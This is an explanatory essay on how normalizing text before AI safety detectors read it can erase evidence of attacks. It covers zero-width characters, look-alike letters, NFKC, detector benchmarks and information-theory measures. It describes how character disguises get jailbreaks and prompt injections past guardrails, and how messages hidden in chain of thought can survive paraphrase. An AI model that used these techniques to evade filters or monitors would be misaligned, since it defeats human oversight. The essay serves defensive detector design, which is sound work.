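# Canonicalizing text versus preserving the evidence that AI safety detectors need

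## How text is transformed on its way to a model and its detectors

A large language model is a program that continues the text it is given, and companies build chat assistants, search tools and software agents around such models. In many of these systems, other software processes the text before it reaches the model. It may convert characters to a standard form, decode a cipher, delete a suspicious passage or paraphrase a whole message. Developers add these steps partly for tidiness and partly for safety, because an attack often depends on the exact form of its text, and changing that form can disrupt it. But the exact form is often also evidence of the attack, so a detector, meaning any rule, classifier or model that reads text and flags attacks or misbehaviour, may do worse on the cleaned text than on the original.

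A jailbreak is an input written to make a model break its safety rules. A prompt injection is a set of instructions planted in material that a model reads, such as a web page, to redirect the model. A jailbreak usually comes from the user, but when an assistant opens a web page containing planted instructions, the user is usually a bystander. Usage varies, and *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) follows the security organisation OWASP in counting jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection.

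### The stages, and where a detector can read

Text reaches a computer as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. An encoding such as UTF-8 maps bytes to characters. UTF-8 can encode 1,112,064 characters, according to *pyscg-0044*, a guide for Python programmers from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Many of these characters look alike on a screen or are invisible. A program called a tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list (common words, fragments of rarer ones), and replaces each token with its number in the list. The target model, which is the model the detector protects or watches, receives only those numbers. Many current models write out some reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer.

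A detector can read at almost any of these points. Luo and Han sort defences into six stages: training, input guard, input modification, inference, output refinement and output guard. An input guard screens a message and may block it, while an input modifier changes the message and passes it on. Inference defences work inside the model as it runs. Output refinement revises the response, and an output guard examines the query and response together.

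*SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 272 studies, uses a coarser division between detection, which "non-invasively flags" bad inputs, outputs or internal states, and mitigation, which intervenes to neutralise them. It classes paraphrasing as mitigation, along with back-translation, which reconstructs a prompt from the model's response to it. The division is sensible for sorting papers, but it doesn't show how the two are combined in a pipeline where the detector runs after the rewriting step.

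Luo and Han come close to this case. They ran 19 attacks on undefended models and kept five as representatives. They also tried 15 defences, alone and in combination, and kept the configurations that did least harm to ordinary answers. They tested these against the five attacks, picked the best at each stage and combined them across stages. The combination they recommend for security-critical systems, which includes an input modifier, cut attack success by an average of 97.4 percent on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. They concede that picking stage by stage finds the best overall pipeline only if the stages do not affect one another. For example, an input modifier might alter queries in ways that change how an output guard behaves. They did not isolate that effect. Their modifiers also work mainly by adding safety instructions or optimised strings to the prompt, so the result is weak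 evidence about rewriting that removes content.

### Kinds of rewriting

Canonicalization is a mapping *f* that converts forms of a text treated as equivalent to one standard form. If two different raw texts *x* and *y* (texts exactly as the system received or generated them) are treated as equivalent, then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*y*), and a detector that gets only the output of *f* cannot tell them apart. Someone therefore has to decide which differences do not matter, usually before knowing how an attacker will use them.

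Normalization canonicalizes text by applying fixed rules to its characters. A standard example is the Unicode form NFKC, which, among other changes, replaces wide variants of letters with the ordinary ones. Decoding is also a kind of canonicalization, since an enciphered sentence and its plaintext both come out as plaintext. Sanitization removes or neutralizes the parts of a text that someone judges dangerous and keeps the rest. Two web pages that differ only in the removed part come out identical, whether that part was a badly worded footer or a planted instruction.

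A paraphraser is a model meant to reword text while keeping its meaning. It canonicalizes text only roughly, because it may word the same input differently on two runs and is not guaranteed to turn equivalent inputs into the same output. Still, many originals could have led to any given paraphrase, so nobody can recover the original wording, punctuation or layout from it.

These losses are deliberate, because a good normalizer reduces the many ways an attacker could write a forbidden word to one. But a model may respond differently to texts that a person would read as equivalent. Hong and colleagues compared models' answers to plain harmful requests with their answers to the same requests rewritten by an attack. Answers went from harmful to harmless in 20.3 percent of cases on models run locally and 4.2 percent on models behind a commercial interface. Some of the rewritten requests were too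 hard for the model to understand. A defender who rewrites prompts can cause the same problem and mistake the model's failure to understand a request for safety.

### One invisible character

An office might run a keyword filter that forwards every message containing "library" to the librarian. Someone could write "The library opens at nine on Sunday" with a zero-width space, a character that takes up no room on the screen, in the middle of "library".

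A sentence can look ordinary to a person even though the word "library" in it contains an eighth, invisible character, which adds three bytes in UTF-8. A filter that searches for the seven letters in a row will not find them. A tokenizer that would normally make "library" one token will probably split this version into several, but a capable target model will very likely still interpret the word correctly. Text is usually normalized because messages altered this way can get past the filter and still be readable to the model.

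So the office adds a separate rule that deletes invisible characters, because NFKC alone does not remove the zero-width space. The filter now matches, but the cleaned sentence is byte-for-byte identical to what an ordinary writer would have typed, so it no longer shows that anyone inserted anything.

The value of that information depends on the text. Invisible characters often have harmless sources. For example, web designers use the zero-width space to mark where a long word may break, and people who copy text from the page copy the character too. It looks more suspicious in the middle of a short English word that is on the filter's list. There it is evidence, meaning a feature of the raw text that makes an attack more or less probable.

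Deleting characters from the input also affects later detectors. If the target model receives the cleaned copy, its chain of thought cannot contain any mention of the deleted characters. An output guard compares the response with the query, so someone has to choose which version of the query it receives. Unless the system keeps the original, no later detector has access to what was deleted.

### Earlier versions of the problem

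Programmers have long dealt with the filter's side of this problem, and their answer is to canonicalize first. *IDS01-J. Normalize strings before validating them*, a Java coding rule from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, describes a program that rejects any input containing angle brackets, because attackers can use them to insert a script into a web page. The faulty version checks the input before normalizing it, so variant brackets pass the check and NFKC then turns them into real ones. Normalizing the input before checking it fixes the fault.

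MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the same mistake with file paths. MITRE also warns against decoding the same input twice, because the second decoding can produce something dangerous after the check. OpenSSF warns that removing characters from a harmless string can also make it unsafe by joining the characters on either side. The check therefore has to come after every change to the text.

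This advice is sound, but it addresses a narrower problem than the one an AI safety detector faces. A web program only has to determine what a string will do once a browser or a file system acts on it, and the final form is enough for that. A jailbreak detector often has to assess whether the sender meant to deceive, and a disguise is evidence about that intent even after software has removed it.

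Network security produced a fuller argument for rewriting. An intrusion detection system monitors the packets entering a site for attacks, but it may interpret them differently from the computer that receives them. If two packets carry conflicting data for the same part of a message, some computers keep the first and some the second, and the monitor cannot tell which the receiving computer will keep. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, proposed a traffic normalizer, a device that sits in the path of the traffic and resolves such ambiguities before the packets reach the monitor or the receiving computer.

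Handley and colleagues recommended normalizing everything one can normalize correctly, even where nobody knows of an attack. This may thwart attacks that the normalizer's designers never noticed, because it removes the freedom those attacks need. They also considered treating odd traffic as a warning sign in itself, but objected that an alarm about possible evasion is much less precise than identifying a particular attack. Real networks also carry a fair amount of strange but harmless traffic, which would set off the alarm.

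Another option was to follow every possible interpretation at once. This works while there are few interpretations, but an attacker can make their number grow exponentially. Normalizing also has drawbacks. For example, raising the hop limit on packets to ensure they arrive breaks the diagnostic tool traceroute, which depends on low limits.

The traffic normalizer gives the monitor and the receiving computer the same stream. A language-model pipeline that normalizes only the detector's copy does not guarantee that the detector and the target model get the same text, because the model still gets the raw version.

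Spam filtering moved in the opposite direction. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) described a filter that learned how strongly each word indicates spam from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. Spammers had begun to misspell words to get past simpler filters, and Graham called one such misspelling "far more damning evidence" than the correctly spelled word. *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) reported that a drug name had a spam probability of .9848 when spelled correctly and .9998 when spelled with a digit in it.

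The size of that gap is somewhat suspect. Much of Graham's legitimate mail was about spam, so it often contained the correct name. Some months earlier, *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) had described the filter as assigning .9998 to any word that had appeared only in spam and no more than ten times, so the figure looks like a cap set by hand rather than a measured rate. The direction of the gap is still believable, since legitimate senders rarely spell a drug's name with a digit.

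Graham's first spam filter discarded evidence by ignoring capitalization and HTML comments. The later version kept capitals and exclamation marks and recorded whether a word appeared in the subject line, a web address or certain other places. Its vocabulary grew from about 23,000 entries to about 187,000. Ten variants of "free", which had all shared a spam probability of .7602, now ranged from .6546 to .9999.

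Preserving distinctions such as capitalization led Graham's filter to mark a legitimate message from Egypt, written entirely in capitals, as spam. Finer distinctions also leave fewer examples of each variant, so the filter used plainer forms when it had no record of an exact one. This amounts to canonicalizing only where the raw form has no history. In a footnote, Graham suggested that if spammers became good at breaking up words, a filter could remove spaces and punctuation and search what remained. Finding words that appeared only after this treatment "would in itself be evidence of spam".

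Research on steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking text or pictures, has names for the two approaches. In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed the prisoners' problem, in which two prisoners must plan an escape through letters that their warden inspects. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) distinguishes passive wardens, who monitor the traffic and raise an alarm, from active wardens, who try to remove any hidden messages. *On Public-Key Steganography in the Presence of an Active Warden* (Craver, 1998) observes that the prisoners' task is much harder when the warden can modify their letters.

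Anderson and Petitcolas describe a censor who changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased". A reply came back asking whether father was dead or deceased. The change would have destroyed any code that depended on the word "dead", but it did not reveal whether such a code existed. The censor learned that only from the reply, which was a matter of luck.

Anderson and Petitcolas point out that choosing one representative from a set of equivalent texts discards information, and that an active warden who knows all the equivalences the prisoners rely on may be able to close the channel completely. However, a message hidden in the places that a story mentions, and in their order, would survive any rewording that left the plot unchanged. Paraphrasing a model's chain of thought, a defence with the same aim, has the same limit.

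### Transform, inspect or compare

Wherever a pipeline changes the form of text, its designer has three choices. The designer can transform the text and use only the result, as the traffic normalizer and the active warden do. The designer can have the detector inspect the raw text, as the passive warden does and as Graham's filter moved toward doing. Or the designer can do both and compare the results. Under this third choice, the keyword filter would run on the cleaned copy of the sentence about the library, and a second check would record that the match appeared only after a deletion.

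Comparing the raw and transformed text takes more work because it requires running two checks, keeping the raw text at least until both have finished, and having a policy for the many harmless differences that Handley and colleagues worried about. It also reveals only what the transformation changes. If an attacker writes in plain, well-spelled prose, the two copies are identical, and the detector can rely only on the words themselves.

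## Working out what a transformation costs a detector

Keeping the raw text repays the effort only if the rewritten copy lacks something that a detector could have used. Information theory has a theorem about such losses. Let X be the raw text, T any transformation of it, and Y the label that a detector tries to predict, such as whether a message is an attack. The mutual information I(Y;X) measures, in bits, how much reading X reduces a reader's uncertainty about Y on average. According to the data processing inequality,

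I(Y;T(X)) ≤ I(Y;X)

In words, no transformation adds information about the label. This holds for paraphrasers that make random choices, and for a language model that uses a wide knowledge of ciphers to decode a message, because the model's only information about that particular message comes from X. The inequality can fail only if a processing step uses another source of information about the label, such as the sender's account history.

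The loss is I(Y;X) − I(Y;T(X)) = I(Y;X|T(X)), the information X provides about Y beyond what T(X) provides. The loss is zero only when X adds no information about Y once T(X) is known, which is always true for reversible transformations. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that replacing every sentence with a unique number would preserve all the mutual information, although the numbers would be nearly useless to work with.

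*Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) proves a matching result for error rates. Preprocessing never lowers the error rate of the optimal classifier, which knows the true probability of each label for every possible input. If real detectors were optimal, it would therefore make sense to always give them the raw text. But they fall short of the optimal classifier, and rewriting can help them for the same reasons they fall short.

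### Why rewriting can still help

An encrypted message holds as much mutual information about its topic as the plaintext does, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure that accounts for the reader's computational limits. They start from a predictive family V, the set of prediction rules the reader can use. Given a text, each rule *f* in V assigns a probability to each label, and its penalty is −log of the probability it assigned to the true label. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is one bit if that probability was one half and two bits if it was one quarter.

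Let Hᵥ(Y|X) be the lowest average penalty that any rule in V can achieve when it reads X, and Hᵥ(Y) the lowest it can achieve without reading anything. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y|X)

If V contains every possible rule, Iᵥ(X → Y) is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, the data processing inequality can fail. In Xu and colleagues' example, V is a set of ordinary language-processing rules and X is encrypted text, so Iᵥ(X → Y) is close to zero, and decrypting X raises it.

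Decryption with the right key loses no information, but usable information can rise even when total information falls. In the office filter example, suppose the family V contains only rules that look for "library" in its normal spelling, and Y is whether the sender tried to get past the filter. Deleting the zero-width space lowers the total information about Y but lets the filter match the word. If people who try to get past the filter use the word more often than other senders, a match is evidence about Y that the filter could not use before.

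The gain from normalizing text depends on the detector. Suppose that for every rule in V that works on normalized text, V also contains a rule that normalizes the raw text and then applies the same test. Normalizing in advance then cannot raise the usable information, because the detector could already do it. A capable language model may come close to meeting this condition for simple disguises. A finding that normalization helps one detector may therefore not hold for another.

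V-information also leaves out the cost of learning. It assumes that the detector finds the best rule in V, which takes training data. Turgeman and Tirer studied that cost in a model where each class is a cloud of points in *d* dimensions. Their classifier averages N training points from each class to estimate the two centres, then assigns a new point to the nearer one. Its error rate is approximately

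Q( √S / √(1 + (d/2S + 1)/N + d/(4SN²)) )

where S measures how far apart the classes are relative to the noise, and Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The number of dimensions appears only in terms that raise the error, and those terms vanish as N grows. A transformation that drops dimensions and leaves the distance between the centres intact therefore lowers this error for every finite N. When Turgeman and Tirer simulated a cut from 2,000 dimensions to 1,000, the error rate fell by about 5 or 6 percent with 10,000 training points.

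This is a modest gain in an idealized setting, and it relies on a transformation chosen to preserve the whole difference between the classes. A text normalizer isn't guaranteed to preserve that difference. If the two classes are "disguised" and "not disguised", the characters it deletes may be all that distinguishes them.

Turgeman and Tirer set aside a simpler case as trivial, but it is probably more common in text moderation. A classifier trained on ordinary text performs badly on text full of invisible characters, and cleaning the input makes it resemble the training data again. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), for example, removing such characters cut one AI-text detector's false accusation rate from 98.5 percent to 1 percent.

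### Measuring the loss

Developers can estimate usable information with ordinary training runs. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) trains one copy of a model on texts and labels and another on empty strings and labels, then takes the difference between their average penalties on held-out examples as the estimate. Repeating the procedure on transformed text estimates how much usable information remains. On a collection of social media posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, the full text gave the language model BERT 0.724 bits about the label. Deleting everything except 50 potentially offensive words left 0.490 bits. This very destructive transformation kept about two thirds of the information BERT could use, which suggests that the dataset is a poor test of understanding.

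To decide whether to keep the raw text, one could train one detector on the normalized copy alone and another on both copies together. The difference in their performance estimates what the raw text adds. Comparing the raw score with the normalized score does not settle the question, because the raw text may be harder to use on its own and still contain information the normalized copy lacks. Hewitt and colleagues developed this method to study the internal layers of language models, but it also fits this question.

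Penalties in bits also don't directly measure what a moderation team cares about. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) generalizes V-information so that accuracy, recall or any other measure of success can replace the logarithmic penalty. The paper uses this generalization to define a "steganographic gap", which compares how much a text helps readers who can decode a hidden message with how much it helps readers who cannot.

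### Harmful content and attempted disguise

All of these quantities depend on the choice of Y, and moderation systems often combine two labels, whether the content is harmful and whether someone tried to disguise it. These don't always coincide, because a person can ask for something dangerous in plain words or disguise a harmless question to see what happens. Deleting invisible characters may preserve everything a detector needs to predict harm, but it removes the direct evidence of disguise, so the detector can only guess at disguise from the content.

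Some detectors mostly predict whether a prompt is adversarial in form, rather than whether it is harmful. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) scored detectors separately on the two. Two specialized tools, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, did well on some sophisticated jailbreaks. Of the undisguised harmful requests, LLM Guard caught none in nine of eleven categories of harm and 3.3 percent in the other two. Prompt Guard did not exceed 20 percent in any category. GPT-4, asked only whether each prompt was harmful, caught more than 80 percent in eight of the eleven. If a paraphraser turned a jailbreak into a plain request before detection, Prompt Guard would probably do worse and GPT-4 might do better.

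Real conversations show a similar split. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, labelled 10,166 messages to an open chatbot and found that 7.10 percent were toxic and 1.75 percent were jailbreak attempts. They tested copies of a small language model trained on older toxicity datasets. The copy trained on six datasets combined flagged 37.2 percent of the toxic messages and 5.1 percent of the jailbreak attempts, while a copy trained on one of the six flagged 61.3 percent of the toxic messages and 80 percent of the jailbreak attempts.

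Lin and colleagues counted jailbreaking as a special case of toxicity, so their labels have no category for a harmless message in jailbreak form. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) includes that category in its dataset. It rewrites harmless requests using real jailbreak tactics, so that models trained on the data do not learn to refuse everything that looks like an attack.

Merging the labels also distorts evaluations. *CourtGuard* (2026) warns that turning ToxicChat's two labels into a single verdict of safe or unsafe can cause systematic disagreement, especially when the chatbot refused the jailbreak. In that case, the user attempted an attack, but the chatbot gave no harmful answer.

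### Ten thousand messages

An invented example shows how the two kinds of evidence combine. A service receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are attacks. Invisible characters disguise 60 of the attacks, and the other 40 are readable. A classifier catches 70 percent of the readable attacks and 10 percent of the disguised ones. It also wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 benign messages, or 1 percent.

On raw text the classifier catches 34 attacks, 28 of them readable and 6 disguised. Normalization makes all 100 attacks readable, so the classifier catches 70. False alarms are assumed to stay at 99. The service then adds a flag that raises an alarm whenever the raw text contains invisible characters. The flag catches all 60 disguised attacks and the classifier catches 28 of the others, which makes 88. If 20 benign messages also contain invisible characters, the flag adds at most 20 false alarms. Precision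 is the share of alarms that are real attacks.

| What the service checks | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 34 | 99 | 26% |
| Normalized text | 70 | 99 | 41% |
| Normalized text and flag, 20 benign messages with invisible characters | 88 | up to 119 | 43% |
| Normalized text and flag, 500 benign messages with invisible characters | 88 | up to 599 | 13% |

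The flag catches 18 attacks that the classifier misses even on normalized text, and it raises 20 false alarms. That is a slightly better ratio than the classifier's own 99 false alarms for 70 attacks. The flag can hit up to 25 benign messages before it lowers precision. At 500, it raises nearly 28 false alarms for each extra attack it catches, and most services would switch it off.

Normalization adds nothing to the total of 88. The flag alone catches every disguised attack, and the remaining attacks are readable without normalization, so the classifier could have been run on raw text. This result depends on letting the flag raise an alarm by itself, which is a crude way to use it.

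We can also measure the same example in bits. Before anyone reads a message, the uncertainty about whether it is an attack is 0.081 bits. If V contains only rules that use the classifier's alarm, usable information is 0.013 bits on raw text and 0.035 bits on normalized text. If the rules can combine the alarm on normalized text with the flag, usable information rises to 0.054 bits, assuming that 20 benign messages contain invisible characters and that the flag and the classifier's alarms are otherwise unrelated. The flag, which comes from the raw text, therefore adds 0.019 bits to what the normalized text provides, even though raw text alone provides less usable information than normalized text.

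### Rarity in legitimate traffic

The last two rows of the table have the same attacks and differ only in their benign traffic. Invisible characters appear in 60 percent of the attacks. With 20 benign carriers, they appear in 0.2 percent of benign messages, so they are about 300 times as common in attacks, and a message that contains them has a 75 percent probability of being an attack. With 500 benign carriers, they are only about 12 times as common in attacks, and the probability falls to 11 percent. For a given frequency among attacks, evidence is more worth keeping the rarer it is in legitimate traffic.

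Evidence can be useful even if it is rare in attacks, as long as it is much rarer in legitimate text. The word "madam" was unusual even in the spam that Graham collected, but it never appeared in his legitimate mail, so his filter gave it a spam probability of .99. A rare feature will still catch few attacks, even if it is strong evidence when it appears.

Even with 500 benign carriers, the flag adds about 0.010 bits, but raising an alarm at every occurrence fails. The service could instead use the flag to set the classifier's sensitivity on the normalized text. Suppose a more sensitive setting catches 90 percent of readable attacks and raises false alarms on 5 percent of benign messages, and the service uses it only where the raw text contained invisible characters. The service would catch 54 of the 60 disguised attacks and 28 of the others, 82 in total, with 119 false alarms and a precision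 of 41 percent. This arrangement needs normalization because the classifier has to be able to read the flagged messages.

Email security already combines evidence in this way. Sublime Security's *Body* (2026), a rule for detecting phishing emails about student loans, matches a message only if the raw text contains clusters of invisible characters and the wording fits the scam. Graham suggested a more flexible filter that treats a feature of the message as a "virtual word" and learns its weight from past mail, as it does for real words.

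Whoever sets the weight needs a good estimate of how often benign messages contain invisible characters, and a small sample will not give one. If a reviewer checks 1,000 benign messages and finds no invisible characters, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3 percent. At that rate, about 30 in 9,900 benign messages would contain them, which is above the break-even point of 25. An average can also hide differences between users. Persian spelling ordinarily uses an invisible character, so the 20 benign carriers might all come from a handful of Persian writers. A flag with few false positives across the whole service would then affect those writers almost exclusively when it was wrong.

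The attackers' rate is even less stable, because they choose it. If they learn about the flag and stop using invisible characters, all 100 attacks are readable and the classifier catches 70. The flag then catches nothing, but the attackers are still worse off than against a classifier that read only raw text, which caught 34.

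## Normalizing characters before a detector reads them

In the example of the ten thousand messages, one deletion made every disguised attack readable. Writers can alter characters in several ways, so a real normalizer usually runs several steps. It typically applies a Unicode normalization form, deletes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters and converts everything to lower case. Developers have reason to run these steps, since *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) found that changes to characters can get attacks past prominent commercial guardrails. But each step also merges spellings that honest writers keep distinct, and much of the damage is to text in languages other than English.

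### NFC and NFKC

Unicode often has more than one way to write a character. "Ç" can be a single character, or a C followed by a separate cedilla that attaches to it. The two look identical but consist of different bytes, so a filter that searches for one misses the other. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines such spellings as canonically equivalent, meaning they represent the same abstract character and should always look and behave the same. Converting text to the form called NFC gives them a single spelling. The conversion splits every composite character into its parts, puts the accents on each letter in a fixed order, then recombines the parts where Unicode has a single character for them.

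NFC does very little harm. It leaves plain English text and text in the basic Western European character set unchanged, and the World Wide Web Consortium recommends it for all web content. It erases only the choice between equivalent encodings of the same character, which the sender's software usually made. That choice might occasionally help an investigator link two messages to the same program, but it probably has no other use to a moderation team.

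NFKC also merges characters that share an identity but may look different, which Unicode calls compatibility equivalents. It changes wide letters to ordinary ones, circled digits to plain ones, and the joined "fi" of a typeset book to an f and an i. This undoes many disguises that replace plain letters with decorative ones from Unicode's mathematical alphabets. But it also turns 10⁹ into 109 and 3¼ into something that reads as 31/4, which could badly mislead a detector that has to judge whether a question involves a dangerous quantity of something.

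The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", because it can remove distinctions that matter to the meaning. The Consortium compares NFKC to converting text to upper or lower case, which helps in finding a word but isn't always a suitable change to the text. This is a reason to search an NFKC copy and keep the original unchanged.

Joining two normalized strings does not always give a normalized string. If the second string begins with a combining accent, the accent attaches to the last letter of the first. A pipeline that normalizes a user's message and a retrieved web page separately, then pastes them into one prompt, has to normalize again at the join.

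### Invisible format characters

Neither form removes the zero-width space, so pipelines delete invisible characters in a separate step. A simple rule deletes everything in Unicode's "format" category, which includes the zero-width space, the soft hyphen, marks that control text direction, and two characters called joiners. This repairs words that someone has split with these characters and removes messages written entirely in them.

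Many languages need some of these characters. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* gives Thai, Khmer, Burmese and Japanese as examples of languages written without visible spaces between words, in which a zero-width space can mark a word boundary or a possible line break. Deleting it leaves Thai text readable but removes a boundary that the writer marked.

Joiners matter more, because they can change a word's meaning. The zero-width non-joiner stops two neighbouring letters from connecting, and the zero-width joiner asks for a closer connection. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Unicode Technical Standard 39, 2026) gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with a non-joiner and "names of" without it. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is misspelled without its non-joiner, and the Sinhala name of Sri Lanka looks unacceptable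 to readers without its joiner. Emoji use joiners too. One family emoji in UnicodeFYI's *Default Ignorable* consists of a man, a woman and a girl linked by joiners, so a filter that deletes joiners leaves three separate emoji.

A detector can probably use the surrounding words to recover from most of this damage. The damage is worse if the pipeline sends the normalized text to the target model, which may then answer a question the Persian writer did not ask.

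A narrower rule would delete joiners only where they have no function. Technical Standard 39 has such a rule for identifiers, such as usernames. It permits the non-joiner where it breaks a connection between cursive letters, as in Persian, and permits both joiners in certain consonant clusters of Indic scripts. Neither condition is met in the middle of an English word. A prompt filter could use the same rule, with an exception for emoji. Some hidden characters could still get through, because most of the joiner sequences that the rule allows in Tamil look the same without the joiner.

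Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) proposed a broader version of this idea for Unicode 18.0 in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*. They were responding to other standards groups' plans to hide metadata in plain text with variation selectors, invisible characters that determine which of two appearances the preceding character has. Their proposal defines eight situations in which an invisible character is misplaced, such as a variation selector with nothing to modify, or two identical joiners in a row. Under the proposal, software should display a misplaced character as a missing glyph, the symbol for a character the font lacks, instead of interpreting or ignoring it. They list prompt injection among the attacks that this would expose.

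The proposal has the advantage of making the evidence visible instead of deleting it, but it helps only human readers because the missing glyph isn't part of a language model's input. The definition is also narrow. A single zero-width space in the middle of "library" fits none of the eight situations, so the message to the office librarian would still look ordinary.

### Look-alike letters

The Cyrillic letter "а" and the Latin letter "a" look the same in most fonts, but NFKC leaves them apart because they are different letters and not variants of one. Technical Standard 39 provides a table of look-alikes and a procedure for comparing strings. The procedure puts the characters in the order in which they appear on a screen, decomposes them, deletes the invisible ones, replaces each remaining character with a standard look-alike and decomposes the result again. The output is called a skeleton.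 Two strings are confusable if

skeleton(*x*) = skeleton(*y*)

The name "paypal" has the same skeleton whether its vowels are Latin or Cyrillic, so the comparison exposes a fake.

Skeletons are hard to read. The developer paultendo points out in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* that the table maps a capital I and the digit 1 to a lower-case l, and the digit 0 to a capital O. "In 2010" therefore becomes "ln 2OlO". The Unicode Consortium describes the skeleton as an intermediate form, similar to a hash code, that is not meant for display and can change between versions of Unicode. A keyword filter can work with skeletons if it converts its keywords the same way, but a classifier trained on ordinary English would have to read text unlike its training data.

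The order of the steps also changes the result. paultendo found 31 characters that NFKC and the look-alike table convert to different letters or digits. One is the long s of old printed books, which NFKC converts to s, the letter it represents, while the table converts it to f, the letter it looks like. The other 30 are decorative versions of I, 0 and 1. A detector that has to understand the text should get the NFKC result, so NFKC should run first. The skeleton procedure does not use NFKC and goes by appearance throughout.

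Replacing look-alike letters does the most damage to text in languages that use those letters. A small table that converts the Cyrillic letters resembling c and o, but has no entry for "н", turns the Russian word "сон" ("dream" or "sleep") into two Latin letters followed by a Cyrillic one. The result is not a word in any language, and it looks like the mixture of scripts that a forger produces.

A mixture of scripts within a word is useful evidence in raw text. Unicode Technical Standard 39 defines a test for it that lists the scripts each character can belong to and checks whether all the characters share one. A Latin word with one Cyrillic letter fails. A detector has to run this test before replacing look-alikes, because replacement removes forged mixtures and creates new ones in ordinary Russian text. The test misses words made entirely of look-alikes, such as "scope" spelled in Cyrillic.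 Searching for those words directly works badly, since the Unicode Consortium expects the search to flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic strings.

For usernames, paultendo recommends rejecting any name that contains a look-alike character, and never rewriting the name. An applicant can easily choose another, but a chat service that rejected messages on the same grounds would lose its Russian and Greek users.

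### Case folding

Case folding treats capital and small letters as the same, so a filter needs only one pattern for a word instead of one for every mix of capitals. It also erases the difference between "AIDS" and "aids", or "Polish" and "polish". Graham's spam filter improved when it began to keep capitals, which suggests that capitalization can provide a good deal of evidence about the sender.

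Case folding loses more information in other languages. Under Unicode's full case folding, the German words "Maße" (measurements) and "Masse" (mass) become identical. Turkish has both a dotted and a dotless i, and the default rules turn the capital dotless letter into the small dotted one, which misspells many Turkish words. Some encodings that represent data as letters also give capital and small letters different values, so case folding makes the encoded text impossible to decode.

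Case folding should usually come after look-alike replacement. The Cyrillic capital "В" looks like a Latin B, but its lowercase form "в" does not look like a b, so if the pipeline folds case first, the look-alike table may no longer match the letter. Replacing look-alikes first causes a different problem with the full table, which turns a capital I into an l before case folding can make it an i. Developers can avoid this by leaving that entry out, which is one reason to use a shorter table.

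### Matching the copy or reporting the changes

Laravel AI Guardrails' *Prompt normalization & confusables* describes how the web application package normalizes a prompt before checking it for forbidden patterns. The package applies NFKC, deletes invisible and control characters, converts Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes to Latin, and changes everything to lower case. Its table of look-alikes is deliberately short to avoid affecting legitimate prompts in other alphabets. The documentation states that a single pattern "catches every disguise", but later says, more believably, that an unusual look-alike can still go undetected.

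The package uses the normalized text only for matching and leaves the stored prompt unchanged. This preserves the evidence of disguise, but the pattern matcher doesn't use it, so a forbidden phrase produces the same match whether it is written plainly or heavily disguised.

PromptShield's *Unicode Normalization Detector* applies NFKC, compares the result with the original character by character, and reports every stretch of text that changed, together with its normalized version. It leaves the prompt itself unchanged, and does not block it or classify it as malicious. Changes that produce simple ASCII text, such as a circled 1 becoming 1, are rated low severity, and less simple ones are rated medium. The examples don't follow this rule very well. A single symbol for "kg" that expands into two letters is rated low, while a black-letter H that becomes one plain H is rated medium.

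In the message about the library, the Laravel package deletes the zero-width space and finds "library" if that word is on its list. PromptShield's normalization detector reports nothing, because NFKC does not change a zero-width space. If someone writes a harmless birthday greeting in decorative letters, the package finds no forbidden phrase, but PromptShield's detector reports each of those letters.

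Some of the characters that PromptShield's detector reports are very common in honest text. Word processors, for example, often replace three dots with a single ellipsis character, which NFKC turns back into three dots. The reports are therefore more useful as input to a classifier than as alarms. *Attacking Only Half the Data* describes a detector by Sai Teja and colleagues that normalizes a text and gives a classifier the discrepancy between the original and normalized versions.

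### Normalizing the training data

A developer can normalize a detector's training text, the text it reads in use, or both. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, tested the combinations on a classifier that separates AI-written from human-written text. This classifier is only a stand-in for a safety detector, since it has the same trouble with altered characters as a jailbreak detector but predicts a different label. RAID, the benchmark they used, also includes attacked versions of human articles, so an odd character is weak evidence of who wrote the text. In a prompt, the same character may be evidence of the sender's intent. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of normalization in a setting where it erases very little useful evidence.

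The normalizer replaced look-alike characters on a chosen list, converted typographic quotation marks and dashes to plain ones, removed accents, deleted all format characters and collapsed repeated spaces. Removing accents is tolerable in English, but it would make the Spanish words "papá" (dad) and "papa" (potato) identical. The character category that the normalizer deletes to remove accents also includes some Hindi vowel signs. Mady and colleagues limit their claims to English.

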